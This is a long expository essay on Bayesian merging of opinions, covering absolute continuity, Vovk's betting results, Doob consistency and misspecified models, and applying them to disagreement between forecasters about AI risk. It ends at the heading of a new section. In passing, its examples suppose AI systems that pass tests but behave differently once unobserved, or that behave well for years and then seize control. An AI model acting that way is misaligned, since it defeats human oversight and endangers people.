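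This seems to me a good answer to the claim that people should expect to fail, but it doesn't remove the sequences on which they would fail.

Adam Elga (2016) accepted that humility can be reasonable and instead rejected one of the theorem's conditions, countable additivity, which is the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. Without it, people can coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. The reply works as a defence of Bayesianism, but it weakens the case for expecting disagreement to disappear, because the proof of merging depends on the same rule.

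All three replies concern how confident a person should be. None of them shows that what the person expects will happen, so Glymour's point still holds.

### Giving up countable additivity

Savage's axioms for rational preference require only finite additivity, which lets a person add up the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events. A person can therefore think that someone will pick a whole number, yet give each number probability zero. In *Merging and testing opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni show that two people can satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever. This is true even under their demanding definition of compatibility, which requires that whenever Ada's probabilities for a series of events shrink to zero, Ben's do too.

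They also show that Ada's opinion merges with every compatible one if and only if it is not a mixture of two different opinions that give the same probability to every finite run of observations. Suppose Ada's opinion is an even mixture of two such opinions, and Ben holds one of them. Both opinions predict any finite run equally well, so no evidence ever shifts Ada's even split between them. Ada and Ben make the same forecasts about any finite number of future observations, but they permanently disagree about some event that depends on the whole infinite stream. Countable additivity rules out such mixtures, because the probabilities of finite runs then determine all the others.

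Some opinions that violate countable additivity still merge with every compatible opinion. So a person who follows Elga may still have the guarantee, but has to check whether it holds.

The same property determines whether a tester can expose a bluffing expert. If experts may announce any opinion that fits Savage's axioms, then for every test that honest experts can expect to pass, an ignorant expert has a way of randomizing the announcement that makes passing likely. Some test can catch the ignorant expert if experts may only announce opinions that merge with all compatible ones.

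### Betting against both forecasters

Vladimir Vovk removes the phrase "almost surely" by replacing probability with money. Ada and Ben each post forecasts, and a gambler starts with one dollar to bet against each at the odds they post. The gambler can never lose more than that dollar and any winnings. If the gambler becomes rich betting against Ada, her forecasts were bad.

Suppose Ada keeps forecasting heads with probability 80%, and Ben with 20%. Against Ada, the gambler makes a bet that multiplies the money by 0.625 on heads and by 2.5 on tails. Ada considers this fair, because 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. Against Ben, the gambler makes the reverse bet. Each toss multiplies one sum by 0.625 and the other by 2.5, so their product grows by a factor of about 1.56. After ten tosses the product is about 87, so at least one of the two sums is more than nine dollars.

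Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, gives an exact formula for forecasts of the next observation. For each round, multiply Ada's and Ben's probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and add up the results. This gives their overlap H, which is 1 if they agree and less if they don't. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With the right bets, the gambler's two sums after N rounds satisfy

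(money won from Ada) × (money won from Ben) = 1 / (H₁ × H₂ × … × H_N)²

where each sum includes the starting dollar. The formula holds after any number of rounds and for any sequence of outcomes.

*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) extends the idea to forecasts of the whole future. The gambler has a strategy that guarantees that either the distance between the forecasts goes to 0 or the gambler becomes infinitely rich against Ada or against Ben. Whenever the forecasts are too far apart, the gambler finds a number of coming observations over which the difference shows up, bets on those, and waits for the results. If this happens infinitely often, the product of the gambler's two sums of money grows without limit.

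Vovk's theorem doesn't require Ada and Ben to conditionalize or to agree on which events are possible. His example is a pair of forecasters who agree about everything except two events. One forecaster gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of zero, and the other does the reverse. Vovk's theorem applies to them, but the two-sided version of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't.

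I find this the most useful of the attempts to say more, because it holds on every sequence and lasting disagreement costs someone money. It still doesn't guarantee agreement, since Ben can keep losing money and keep his opinion. It also doesn't identify in advance who will lose. Vovk notes that the result for the whole future is only asymptotic, so there is no formula for how long the gambler will need.

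### Naming the streams on which people agree

Another approach describes the set of streams on which agreement occurs using algorithmic randomness, a theory of what makes an individual infinite sequence look random. Roughly, a sequence is random for Ada if it has no pattern that a computer program could test for and to which she gives probability zero. If Ada is sure that a coin is fair, a sequence that alternates between heads and tails forever is not random for her, and neither is one in which the long-run share of heads is two thirds.

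In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando applies this to people whose probabilities a program could compute. If every sequence random for Ben is also random for Ada, Ben is almost sure that their forecasts will merge. Random sequences are unpredictable digit by digit but obey statistical laws in the long run, so Zaffora Blando interprets this condition as a shared belief about how regular nature is.

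That result still holds only "almost surely". For forecasts of the next observation, Huttegger and colleagues identify the individual sequences along which opinions merge. Their result concerns a computable opinion that gives positive probability to every finite run of observations. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for that opinion exactly when the opinion merges weakly along it with every computable opinion that starts out close enough, and does so fast enough that the remaining differences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, have a finite sum. Two opinions are close enough if the expected logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the data stays below some fixed bound.

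So the streams that Earman worried the theorem might leave out are those that break some statistical law the person takes for granted. But nobody can check whether the actual stream is one of them, because any finite beginning can continue randomly or non-randomly.

The coin with a bias of 0.65 also shows that failing the test doesn't have to matter. A program can test for a long-run share of exactly 0.65, so the coin's streams are not random for either the sceptic or the optimist. Each will therefore fail to merge, in this demanding sense, with some nearby opinion, but the two still merge with each other.

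### Certainty about agreement on AI risk

Suppose one person from the concerned group and one from the sceptical group watch the same evidence about AI, conditionalize on it, and agree on which events are possible. Each can coherently be certain that their forecasts will merge. But this certainty follows from their priors alone, so they would have it before the first observation and however AI development actually went. An outsider who learns that both are certain finds out that their priors are compatible, but gets no further evidence that they will in fact agree.

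The fixed-bias coin suggests that a claim about the world would require knowing what kind of process produces the evidence. For the coin, that process is a series of independent tosses with the same unknown chance of heads. There is no comparably well-established model of how AI systems change from one generation to the next.

The certainty also depends on both people becoming sure of each observation. A test for deception in an AI system may make them more confident, but not sure, that the system deceives. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) studies people who update on such uncertain evidence. Their opinions still merge when the evidence is "uncertain but solid", but not always when it is "fluid". Huttegger concludes that rational disagreement can be expected to last in many situations.

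Vovk's gambler gives the two groups a more practical test. If they keep posting very different probabilities for events that will soon be settled, at least one group will build up a visibly bad record. If their forecasts differ only about the more distant future, the gambler has to bet on those later events and wait for them to be settled.

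## When one side gives zero probability to what the other thinks possible

Premise 2 of the wash-out argument is the mutual form of the theorem's absolute continuity condition. It requires Ada and Ben to give zero probability to exactly the same events.

Whether absolute continuity holds has little to do with how far apart Ada's and Ben's probabilities are. If Ada gives an event 0.99 and Ben gives it 0.01, the event doesn't prevent merging. If she gives it 0.000001 and he gives it 0, the condition fails, although the gap between them is almost a million times smaller. Nielsen and Stewart use these two pairs to argue that absolute continuity is a poor measure of how radical a disagreement is. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 in favor of the event raises a probability of 1% to 50% but leaves a probability of 0 unchanged.

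The condition can also hold in one direction but not the other. Suppose the only event that Ben gives zero probability and Ada doesn't is the one she gives 0.000001, and that Ben gives zero to every event Ada does. Ben's opinion is then still absolutely continuous with respect to Ada's. So Ben can be certain that their forecasts will merge, but Ada can't, because she thinks the event he rules out is possible.

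### Zeros that no observation reveals

Evidence can quickly show that some assignments of zero probability were mistaken. If Ben gives probability zero to ten heads in a row and the coin lands heads ten times, conditionalization requires him to divide by zero. It therefore gives him no new opinion, though he knows that something was wrong with his old one.

In other cases, each side can give zero probability to the other's hypothesis without ever seeing anything it had ruled out. Suppose Ada is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and Ben is certain that the probability is 0.75. Both think every finite run of tosses is possible, but neither will change their estimate, because neither has another hypothesis to move towards. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, the exact sequence is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times more probable on Ada's opinion than on Ben's, yet Ben still gives heads a probability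 of 0.75 on the next toss.

These two opinions are mutually singular because Ada is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.30, and Ben gives that event probability zero. The distance between their forecasts is 0.45 for the next toss, 0.87 for the next ten and 1 for the whole future, and no data will change these numbers. QuantEcon proves more generally that if two people's opinions are mutually singular but they agree on which finite records are possible, the distance over the whole future is 1 at every step, almost surely for both of them.

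Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, used bets to show that lasting disagreement always involves one side giving zero probability to something the other thinks possible. Suppose Ben pays Ada $2.33 whenever the coin lands tails, and Ada pays Ben $2.11 whenever it lands heads. Each expects to win a dollar per toss. By the law of large numbers, Ada is certain that her average winnings will approach one dollar per toss, while Ben is certain that her average loss will approach one dollar per toss, an outcome to which Ada gives zero probability.

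Their proof extends this to any two people whose forecasts keep differing by more than some fixed amount. The two settle each bet before making the next, which keeps the bets uncorrelated, so a law of large numbers still applies. If Ben gives positive probability to such disagreement lasting forever, he also gives positive probability to it lasting forever while he wins on average, an event to which Ada gives probability zero.

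Miller and Sanchirico take this as a criticism of the theorem. Absolute continuity is a stronger condition than it sounds, because it requires agreement about every conceivable long-run statistic. If one person is certain where some average will settle, the other must be certain of it too. They argue that unless someone can give the condition an independent meaning, it becomes "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence". In that case, assuming the condition is close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

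### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that absolute continuity is necessary for merging as well as sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart derive this from their more general Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, which also covers people who only partly meet the condition.

Let P be Ada's opinion and Q be Ben's. By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue's, we can always split P into two ingredients:

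P = δ × Pₐ + (1 − δ) × Pₛ

Here Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pₛ and Q are mutually singular. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and Nielsen and Stewart call it the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. δ is 1 when the Blackwell–Dubins condition holds, and 0 for the two people who are certain of different coins.

The law needs two assumptions about the evidence. It must be complete, so that it eventually settles every question the parties care about. It must also be shared, which here means that Ben thinks possible any finite record that Ada does. The law is then:

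*P gives probability δ to merging with Q, and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1.*

The proof treats Ada's opinion as a mixture of Pₐ and Pₛ. With probability δ, the observations come from Pₐ. Since Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to both P and Q, Ada's and Ben's forecasts both merge with those of Pₐ, and therefore with each other. With probability 1 − δ, the observations come from Pₛ. Ada's forecasts then merge with those of Pₛ, because Pₛ is part of her opinion. But Pₛ gives probability 1 to some event to which Ben gives zero, and no observation can raise his probability above zero. Ben's forecasts therefore stay at distance 1 from those of Pₛ, and the distance between Ada's forecasts and Ben's approaches 1.

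Ada can't coherently give positive probability to anything in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. The necessity result also follows, because Ada can be certain of merging only if δ is 1.

Nielsen and Stewart stress that they relax the classic theorem's assumption only slightly. Ada still gives zero probability to every finite record that Ben rules out, so the problem arises only from events that no finite amount of evidence can decide. Because even this small change allows maximal disagreement, they regard the classic theorem as largely a product of its strong assumption.

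### A sceptic whose model excludes one kind of process

An invented example shows how the law would apply to AI. Fay, a concerned forecaster, and Gus, a sceptic, watch a long series of safety tests on AI systems. Each test ends in a pass or a serious failure. Gus is certain that the tests are independent and that each has a 5% chance of failure. Fay gives his account a 90% probability and gives the other 10% to a process that his model excludes, in which each test has a 20% chance of failure. Fay's δ with respect to Gus is therefore 0.9.

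The distance between their forecasts of the whole future always equals Fay's current probability for the excluded process, because they would agree completely if Gus's account were true, and the two accounts imply different long-run failure rates. Each failure multiplies Fay's odds on the excluded process by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each pass multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The table is calculated for failures arriving at exactly the expected rate.

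| Tests seen | Failures if Gus's account is true | Distance | Failures if the excluded process is real | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.017 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.003 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.99999 |

In either case Fay finds out which account is true, and Gus's forecast never moves. Fay gives 90% probability to the case in the middle columns, where she comes to agree with Gus, and 10% to the case in the right-hand columns, where they end up almost as far apart as two people can be. Gus is certain that the evidence will settle their dispute, because Fay rules out nothing that he thinks possible and he gives the right-hand case zero probability. That zero would prevent agreement if the right-hand case were true.

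According to Gus's model, the chance of 20 or more failures in 100 tests is about one in ten million. A real sceptic would probably have begun to doubt the model long before the 20th failure. Gus can't come to doubt it by conditionalizing, because his prior contains no alternative. If he throws out the model and starts again, he and Fay may well come to agree. But the theorem doesn't cover that case, because he is no longer conditionalizing from his original prior, as premise 1 requires.

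A distance of 1 means only that the two disagree completely about *some* event, here the long-run rate of failure, which may not be the event that matters most. In the last row, Fay gives the next test about a 20% chance of failing and Gus gives it 5%, which is a serious disagreement but far from total.

The example also depends on complete evidence. Suppose the excluded process led to the same test results that Gus's account predicts, and differed only in how the systems behaved once people stopped testing them. Fay's probability for that process would then stay at 10% however many tests she saw, and her opinions and Gus's would neither merge nor polarize.

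### Can reason require people to avoid zeros?

Perhaps reasonable people should avoid this problem by never assigning a probability of zero. Statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. *Giving Up Certainties* (1991) describes a similar view held by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that only truths of logic and mathematics get probability 1 and only their denials get 0. A related requirement, called regularity, is that a person should give positive probability to every event that contains at least one possible outcome. Nielsen and Stewart note that it has wide support among philosophers.

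For a short list of hypotheses, the advice is good and has almost no downside. Suppose Gus had given Fay's process a probability of one in a million. After 40 tests with 8 failures, he would still give it only 0.03%, and nobody could have told him apart from someone who gave it a probability of zero. After 100 tests with 20 failures, he would give it 54%, and after 120 tests with 24 failures, 95%.

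But nobody can follow the rule for every event at once. A coin's exact bias could be any number between 0 and 1. At most nine of these values can each have a probability above 10%, because ten would add up to more than 100%. At most 99 can each have a probability above 1%, and so on. All the values with positive probability therefore fit on a single numbered list, which may be endless. No such list can include every number between 0 and 1, so everyone has to give zero probability to almost all of them. The same is true of endless sequences of tosses.

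According to Miller and Sanchirico, absolute continuity seems plausible because people carry over intuitions from short lists of possibilities, where giving one of them zero probability is plainly dogmatic. In their example, someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives the same probability to every sequence of a given length, which looks as open-minded as possible. But this person is also certain that the long-run share of heads will be one half, and is certain about a great many other long-run statistics.

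Even people who aren't dogmatic in any ordinary sense can fail the condition. Suppose Ada gives a 50% chance that a coin is exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over all possible biases, while Eli, as before, spreads everything evenly. Eli gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.5, so Ada's δ with respect to Eli is 0.5. If they see 50 heads in 100 tosses, the distance between their probabilities over the whole future rises from 0.5 to 0.89. With 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it reaches 0.99. At both points, they both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss.

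If the coin really is fair, the two opinions merge weakly but do not merge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows more generally that forecasts of the near future can come together at almost all times without absolute continuity, for example when one opinion is spread out around the other, as Eli's is around the fair coin.

### Which zeros should people share?

A more modest duty would be to avoid giving zero probability to anything other people think possible. Nielsen and Stewart ask which other people this means. When there are too many possibilities to list, no single opinion gives positive probability to everything that someone might think possible. Comparing everyone with a common standard doesn't help either. Suppose the standard is a uniform distribution over all biases from 0 to 1, and one person spreads their probability over the lower half while another spreads theirs over the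 upper half. Both opinions are absolutely continuous with respect to the standard, but they are mutually singular.

People could secure absolute continuity by agreeing in advance on a list of hypotheses and giving each some weight. Miller and Sanchirico object that this only moves the problem, since someone has to choose the list. They make the same objection to Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth", the assumption that a person's opinion is a mixture that includes the true process. The most ambitious such list is the universal prior, which gives positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *Understanding the Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, a LessWrong essay, points out that even this list could omit the truth if the universe is not computable.

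Miller and Sanchirico also describe opinions in a way that makes agreement look surprising. An opinion about an endless series of tosses amounts to a separate forecast of the next toss for every possible record of earlier tosses, and Bayes' rule doesn't require these forecasts to resemble each other. If two people pick every forecast at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 33 percentage points on average, however many tosses they have seen. Their overlap, measured with square roots as in Vovk's betting formula, shrinks by a ninth per toss on average, so their opinions are almost surely mutually singular.

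Real people don't form opinions like this. They often agree that they are watching repeated trials with an unknown chance, and Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is then reasonable. But in that case their opinions merge mostly because they agreed on the form of the model before the first observation.

Other rules of reasoning don't ensure that people give zero probability to the same possibilities. One popular candidate, the Principal Principle, tells people to match their probabilities to any objective chances they know. Nielsen and Stewart reply that known chances usually fix only a small part of a person's opinions, which leaves plenty of room for people to assign zero to different possibilities. For AI, where there are few agreed chances, that part would be even smaller.

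The philosopher John Earman suggested in 1992 that giving zero probability to the same things might be part of what makes people a scientific community. Physicists who refuse to consider perpetual motion machines would be an example. On this view, we should expect opinions to merge within a community, and two groups with different zeros belong to different communities. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this makes shared zeros part of the definition of a community, so it can't show that real communities have them. *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology* (2008) goes further and casts doubt on whether communities with substantial agreement really exist. Earman's suggestion also helps little with AI risk, because we would have to know whether the concerned and sceptical groups share their zeros before we could tell whether they form one community.

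All this makes a strong case against a general duty, but a weaker one against a limited duty to a particular opponent. Gus can satisfy the condition with respect to Fay without imagining every possible process. If he mixed her whole opinion into his own with a weight of one in a million, his opinion would give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under hers. If Fay did the same with his opinion, the absolute continuity would be mutual. In practice, nobody can write down a complete opinion about the future of AI, but two people can describe the processes they have in mind, and each can give the other's some weight.

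### When a whole group reaches consensus

The dispute about AI involves many people, and it isn't obvious that a condition for pairs is enough for a larger group. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld studied this question in a 1990 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, states the 1990 paper's main result.

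If the forecasters on a finite panel are mutually absolutely continuous, meaning they give zero probability to the same events, then their opinions and all weighted averages of them almost surely merge uniformly. For any tolerance, there comes a point after which no two opinions in this infinite set ever differ by more than that.

The proof is short. If someone's opinion is a weighted average of the panel's opinions, then conditionalizing gives a weighted average of the panel's updated opinions, with new weights. Two such averages can't be further apart than the two panel members who are furthest apart. A finite panel has finitely many pairs, so everyone is within the tolerance once the last pair of panel members is.

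Larger sets of opinions may not merge uniformly. If every prior between 0 and 1 that a coin is loaded is held by someone in a crowd, the crowd includes people at least as stubborn as Cleo. Each pair merges, but there is no point by which every pair has merged. Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that uniform merging can fail even for compact sets, in which a finite number of opinions come within any chosen distance of all the rest. Weaker kinds of merging still hold for those sets.

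The result for finite panels also relaxes premise 1. A forecaster could arbitrarily adopt one panel member's updated opinion this year and another's next year, and would still converge with everyone else. Stewart and Nielsen doubt that this is very deep, since anyone who stays within a shrinking margin of a good Bayesian will also converge. Still, it suggests that people can reach consensus even if they update somewhat inconsistently.

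If one panel member gives zero probability to an event that the others think possible, the group's opinions are no longer guaranteed to merge. The panel's average is more robust because it gives zero only to events that every member has ruled out. Each member's opinion is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the average, so each can be certain that the average will merge with their own forecasts. This holds even if two members are as far apart as the people with the 0.30 and 0.75 coins, in which case at least one of them is wrong about which forecasts the average will approach.

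### Do sceptics about AI risk really assign zero?

The sceptical group's median probability of existential catastrophe is 0.12%, but someone who gives catastrophe a positive probability can still give zero probability to particular courses of events.

A sceptic might arrive at 0.12% by considering only people who misuse AI to make weapons, with a model of AI that excludes systems that behave well for years and then seize control. A concerned forecaster at 20% might put half of that on such a scenario. If the sceptic gives it a probability of exactly zero, δ is at most 0.9. A second sceptic might give the same 0.12% answer to the headline question but spread it thinly over every scenario the concerned forecaster has in mind, in which case δ could be 1.

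A small gap on the headline question doesn't help either. Someone who says 19%, all of it from misuse, is only one percentage point away from the concerned forecaster but has the same problem as the first sceptic.

Published forecasts show few signs of true zeros. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance of causing human extinction by 2030. Some superforecasters may still have answered zero, since the median stays positive as long as fewer than half of them do.

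Reported probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, "0%" could mean anything below half a percent. The organizers showed participants one earlier estimate of AI risk given as "0 to 10%", where the zero might be exact or rounded. When the project asked the general public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another. Someone whose answer depends that much on the wording probably has no settled view about whether the true figure is tiny or zero.

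People's reasons reveal more than their numbers about whether they give a scenario zero probability. One participant recalled a team member who held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. That belief is much closer to a true zero than any published probability, because it rules out a whole class of causes. A sceptic who calls a scenario "impossible" may also be ruling it out completely, or may only mean that it is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

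To find out whether the sceptic's probability is really zero, one could describe a particular course of events, ask for the odds, and then ask what observations would raise them. If the sceptic says one in a million, evidence that doubled the odds twenty times would bring the probability to about 50%. If no observation would raise the odds, the sceptic probably does assign zero probability.

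## Hypotheses that neither side has considered

You can ask for someone's odds on a course of events only if somebody has described it. Even if Fay and Gus each give some weight to every process the other can describe, the observations may come from a process that neither of them can describe.

In that case they can agree and both be wrong. In the earlier safety-test example, Gus was certain that the failure rate was 5%, while Fay gave 90% probability to 5% and 10% to a rate of 20%. Suppose the real rate is 10%. Fay's probability for the 20% rate falls to about 2% after 100 tests with 10 failures, and to about 0.02% after 400 tests with 40 failures. Fay and Gus now give almost the same probabilities to all future test results, and both expect about half as many failures as will occur.

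If the failure rate is 5%, a set of 400 tests will produce 40 or more failures only about once in 30,000 sets. But conditionalization only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so it can't show that all of them fit badly.

### When opinions converge to the truth

Joseph Doob proved the basic theorem about reaching the truth in 1949. It concerns independent observations from one fixed process, and it assumes that no two hypotheses give the same probabilities to every observation. If a random draw from Ada's prior picks the true hypothesis, then with probability 1 her posterior will concentrate more and more tightly around it. So she will find the truth unless it belongs to a certain set of hypotheses to which she gave zero probability in total.

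That set of exceptions can include almost everything. Gus puts all his prior probability on a 5% rate, so the theorem guarantees only that he will be right if the rate is 5%. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, accepts this criticism but replies that a well-chosen prior can keep the exceptions few. That holds for models with a fixed number of unknown quantities, such as a coin's bias. In models that allow any distribution over infinitely many outcomes, there can be very many exceptions even if the prior looks sensible.

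Bayesians had dismissed the priors in David Freedman's 1963 counterexamples as ones nobody would use. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) therefore examined priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. In one case, a statistician measures an unknown quantity with errors that are symmetric around zero but otherwise of unknown shape. The statistician uses a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over all possible distributions, and centres it on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never settles on the true value. In large samples, it is about equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount.

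Diaconis and Freedman's sketch of the proof shows why. If almost all errors are close to +3 or −3, a Cauchy curve fits the data best when its centre is near one of the two clusters, about 2.8 away from the true value, and worse when its centre is in the gap between them. More data increase this difference in fit. The average of the measurements would have converged to the true value. They concluded that in problems with very many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

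They also proved that, in models of repeated trials and under mild conditions, Ada's prior leads to the truth, whatever the truth is, if and only if everyone with any other prior is certain that Ada's forecasts will merge with theirs. This is a weaker kind of merging, which compares forecasts only through the averages of smoothly varying quantities. So agreement with one opponent is poor evidence that Ada's prior is a good one, because the result requires a guarantee of agreement with every possible opponent.

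*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a simpler failure. An analyst wants to learn the distribution of a continuous measurement, such as exact height. The analyst uses a Dirichlet prior built around a guess at the distribution, with a number α that sets how many observations the guess is worth. The analyst isn't sure how large α should be, so they infer it from the data. Under this prior, some observations should repeat exactly, and fewer should repeat if α is large. Exact heights never repeat, so every new one is evidence for a larger α, and therefore for trusting the guess more.

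The outcome depends on how fast the analyst's prior for α falls off at large values. If it falls off as fast as a normal curve, the posterior converges to the true distribution. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the guess keeps a weight of about 32% forever, according to Linero's formula. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, the posterior converges to the guess, however wrong it is. Linero encountered this mistake as a reviewer.

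The example also shows how the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can mislead people. Suppose Ada uses the normal curve for α, Ben uses the half-Cauchy, and they agree about everything else. Both consider every positive value of α possible, so they give zero probability to the same events and are both certain that their forecasts will merge. Both are also certain that some observations will repeat, but none do, and Ada's forecasts approach the truth while Ben's return to the guess.

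### When every listed hypothesis is false

Learning from a list that leaves out the truth still follows a rule. To state it, we need a measure of how far a hypothesis q is from the true process p. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = sum over outcomes of p(outcome) × ln( p(outcome) / q(outcome) )

This is the average per observation of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the truth against q. It is zero only if p and q are the same. For Ada and Ben's loaded coin, the average term of 0.13 in Savage's argument was the divergence of "fair" from the truth. If the safety tests really fail 10% of the time, four possible hypotheses have the following divergences.

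| Failure rate in the hypothesis | Divergence from a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.144 |
| 5% | 0.021 |
| 20% | 0.037 |
| 40% | 0.226 |

In percentage points, 1% is closer to 10% than 20% is, but its divergence from 10% is almost four times as large because a failure is so improbable at a 1% rate.

On average, each test shifts the log odds between two hypotheses toward the closer one, by the difference between their divergences. The posterior therefore settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Berk (1966) first worked this out in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to very rich models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Their extension requires that the prior give enough probability to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis and that the model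 not be too complex.

Fay and Gus now start with different lists of hypotheses. Fay considers failure rates of 20% and 40%, Gus considers 1% and 5%, and each starts with even odds. After 100 tests with 10 failures, Fay is more than 99.9999% sure of 20%, and Gus is more than 99.999% sure of 5%. Although they have seen the same tests and updated correctly, their forecasts for the next test will stay 15 percentage points apart.

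If Fay and Gus had thought of the 10% rate and each given it a prior of even one in a million, it would typically have become Fay's leading hypothesis after about 360 tests and Gus's after about 640. More generally, Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that for repeated trials the posterior converges to the truth if the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within any given divergence of the truth, however small. The prior of Linero's analyst doesn't meet this condition, because every distribution that a Dirichlet prior can produce has an infinite divergence from a continuous truth.

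Small changes in the truth can cause large changes in what people end up believing. With 5% and 20% on the list, Fay becomes certain of 5% if the true rate is 10%, and of 20% if it is 12%. The two hypotheses are equally close to the truth when the true rate is about 11%. At exactly that point, Fay swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Berk gave an example of this endless movement among equally close hypotheses. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) finds similar jumps for a single learner whose model is only slightly wrong. It also describes a 2020 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii that people who learn by watching what others do can all become certain of the same false claim if they are even slightly wrong about how other people vary.

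Berk's result assumes that the observations keep coming from the same source, but people who act on their beliefs can change what they observe. Suppose a company thinks its systems are safe and deploys them widely, which reveals failures. It then becomes cautious, sees few failures and regains its confidence. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls such a pattern self-defeating and shows that the learner's posterior can keep changing even with unlimited data. Overconfident people can instead settle on a mistaken belief, if their choices produce data that seem to confirm it.

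A false model can still answer some questions correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can recover the true curve relating two quantities. But the posterior does not always converge on the best available answer. Grünwald and Langford constructed a classification problem in which the Bayesian method's error rate stays above the lowest achievable rate no matter how much data there is, even with an infinite list of hypotheses.

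### A hypothesis called "something else"

People who suspect that their list of hypotheses is incomplete can add an entry for everything they have left out. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this catch-all hypothesis in 1970 to help scientists stay open-minded, and advised against giving it a numerical probability. In 1992 John Earman described new theories as "shaved off" the catch-all, meaning that each new theory is given part of the catch-all's probability while the probabilities of the older theories stay the same.

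Earman wasn't satisfied with reserving some probability for theories no one has thought of yet. Later theories would get smaller and smaller shares of it, and the approach fits badly with scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new ideas. Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives (2006) suggests that the reserve should be large. Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists have probably missed some too.

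Updating is the greater difficulty. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes test positive. It then occurs to the inspector that the test strips might be contaminated.

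Suppose the inspector had begun with 49.5% for each kind of kitchen and 1% for "something else". Five positives have a probability of 0.00032 in a careless kitchen and one in ten billion in a careful one. The posterior for the careless kitchen is then

0.495 × 0.00032 / (0.495 × 0.00032 + 0.495 × 0.0000000001 + 0.01 × x)

where x is the probability of five positives given "something else". Nobody knows x, because "something else" makes no predictions. If x is 0, the posterior is almost 100%. If "something else" makes each result as uncertain as a fair coin toss, x is 1/32 and the posterior is 34%. If x is 1, as it would be with contaminated strips, the posterior is 1.6%.

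In an exchange reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), one speaker held that a "something else" hypothesis is workable as long as we honestly think it improbable. The inspector's case shows that thinking it improbable isn't enough. A prior of 1% on "something else" is harmless while some listed hypothesis explains the data well, but if no listed hypothesis does, that 1% can matter more than everything else.

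One response is to leave the catch-all out of the calculations. Five positives make the careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one, whatever x is. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a reasoner who reports only probabilities that assume one of the listed hypotheses is true, and makes room for a new hypothesis by scaling down the probabilities of the others in proportion. This reasoner can still compare the listed hypotheses but can't give their absolute probabilities, which is a serious loss in the dispute over AI risk because the headline number there is an absolute probability.

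Even people who add the true hypothesis may not come to believe it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that an endless supply of false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far, can keep taking probability away from the true one. For example, after every AI incident, someone could invent a new theory on which exactly the incidents so far were bound to happen. To fix this, Sterkenburg and de Heide give a new hypothesis no credit for old data. They treat it as having made the same predictions as the reasoner until it was proposed, so it can gain probability only by predicting new observations better. With this fix, once someone proposes the true hypothesis, the reasoner's forecasts will merge weakly with it. The drawback is that the five positives no longer count as evidence that the strips are contaminated, so the inspector would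 have to test more dishes.

### Opponents who are learning too

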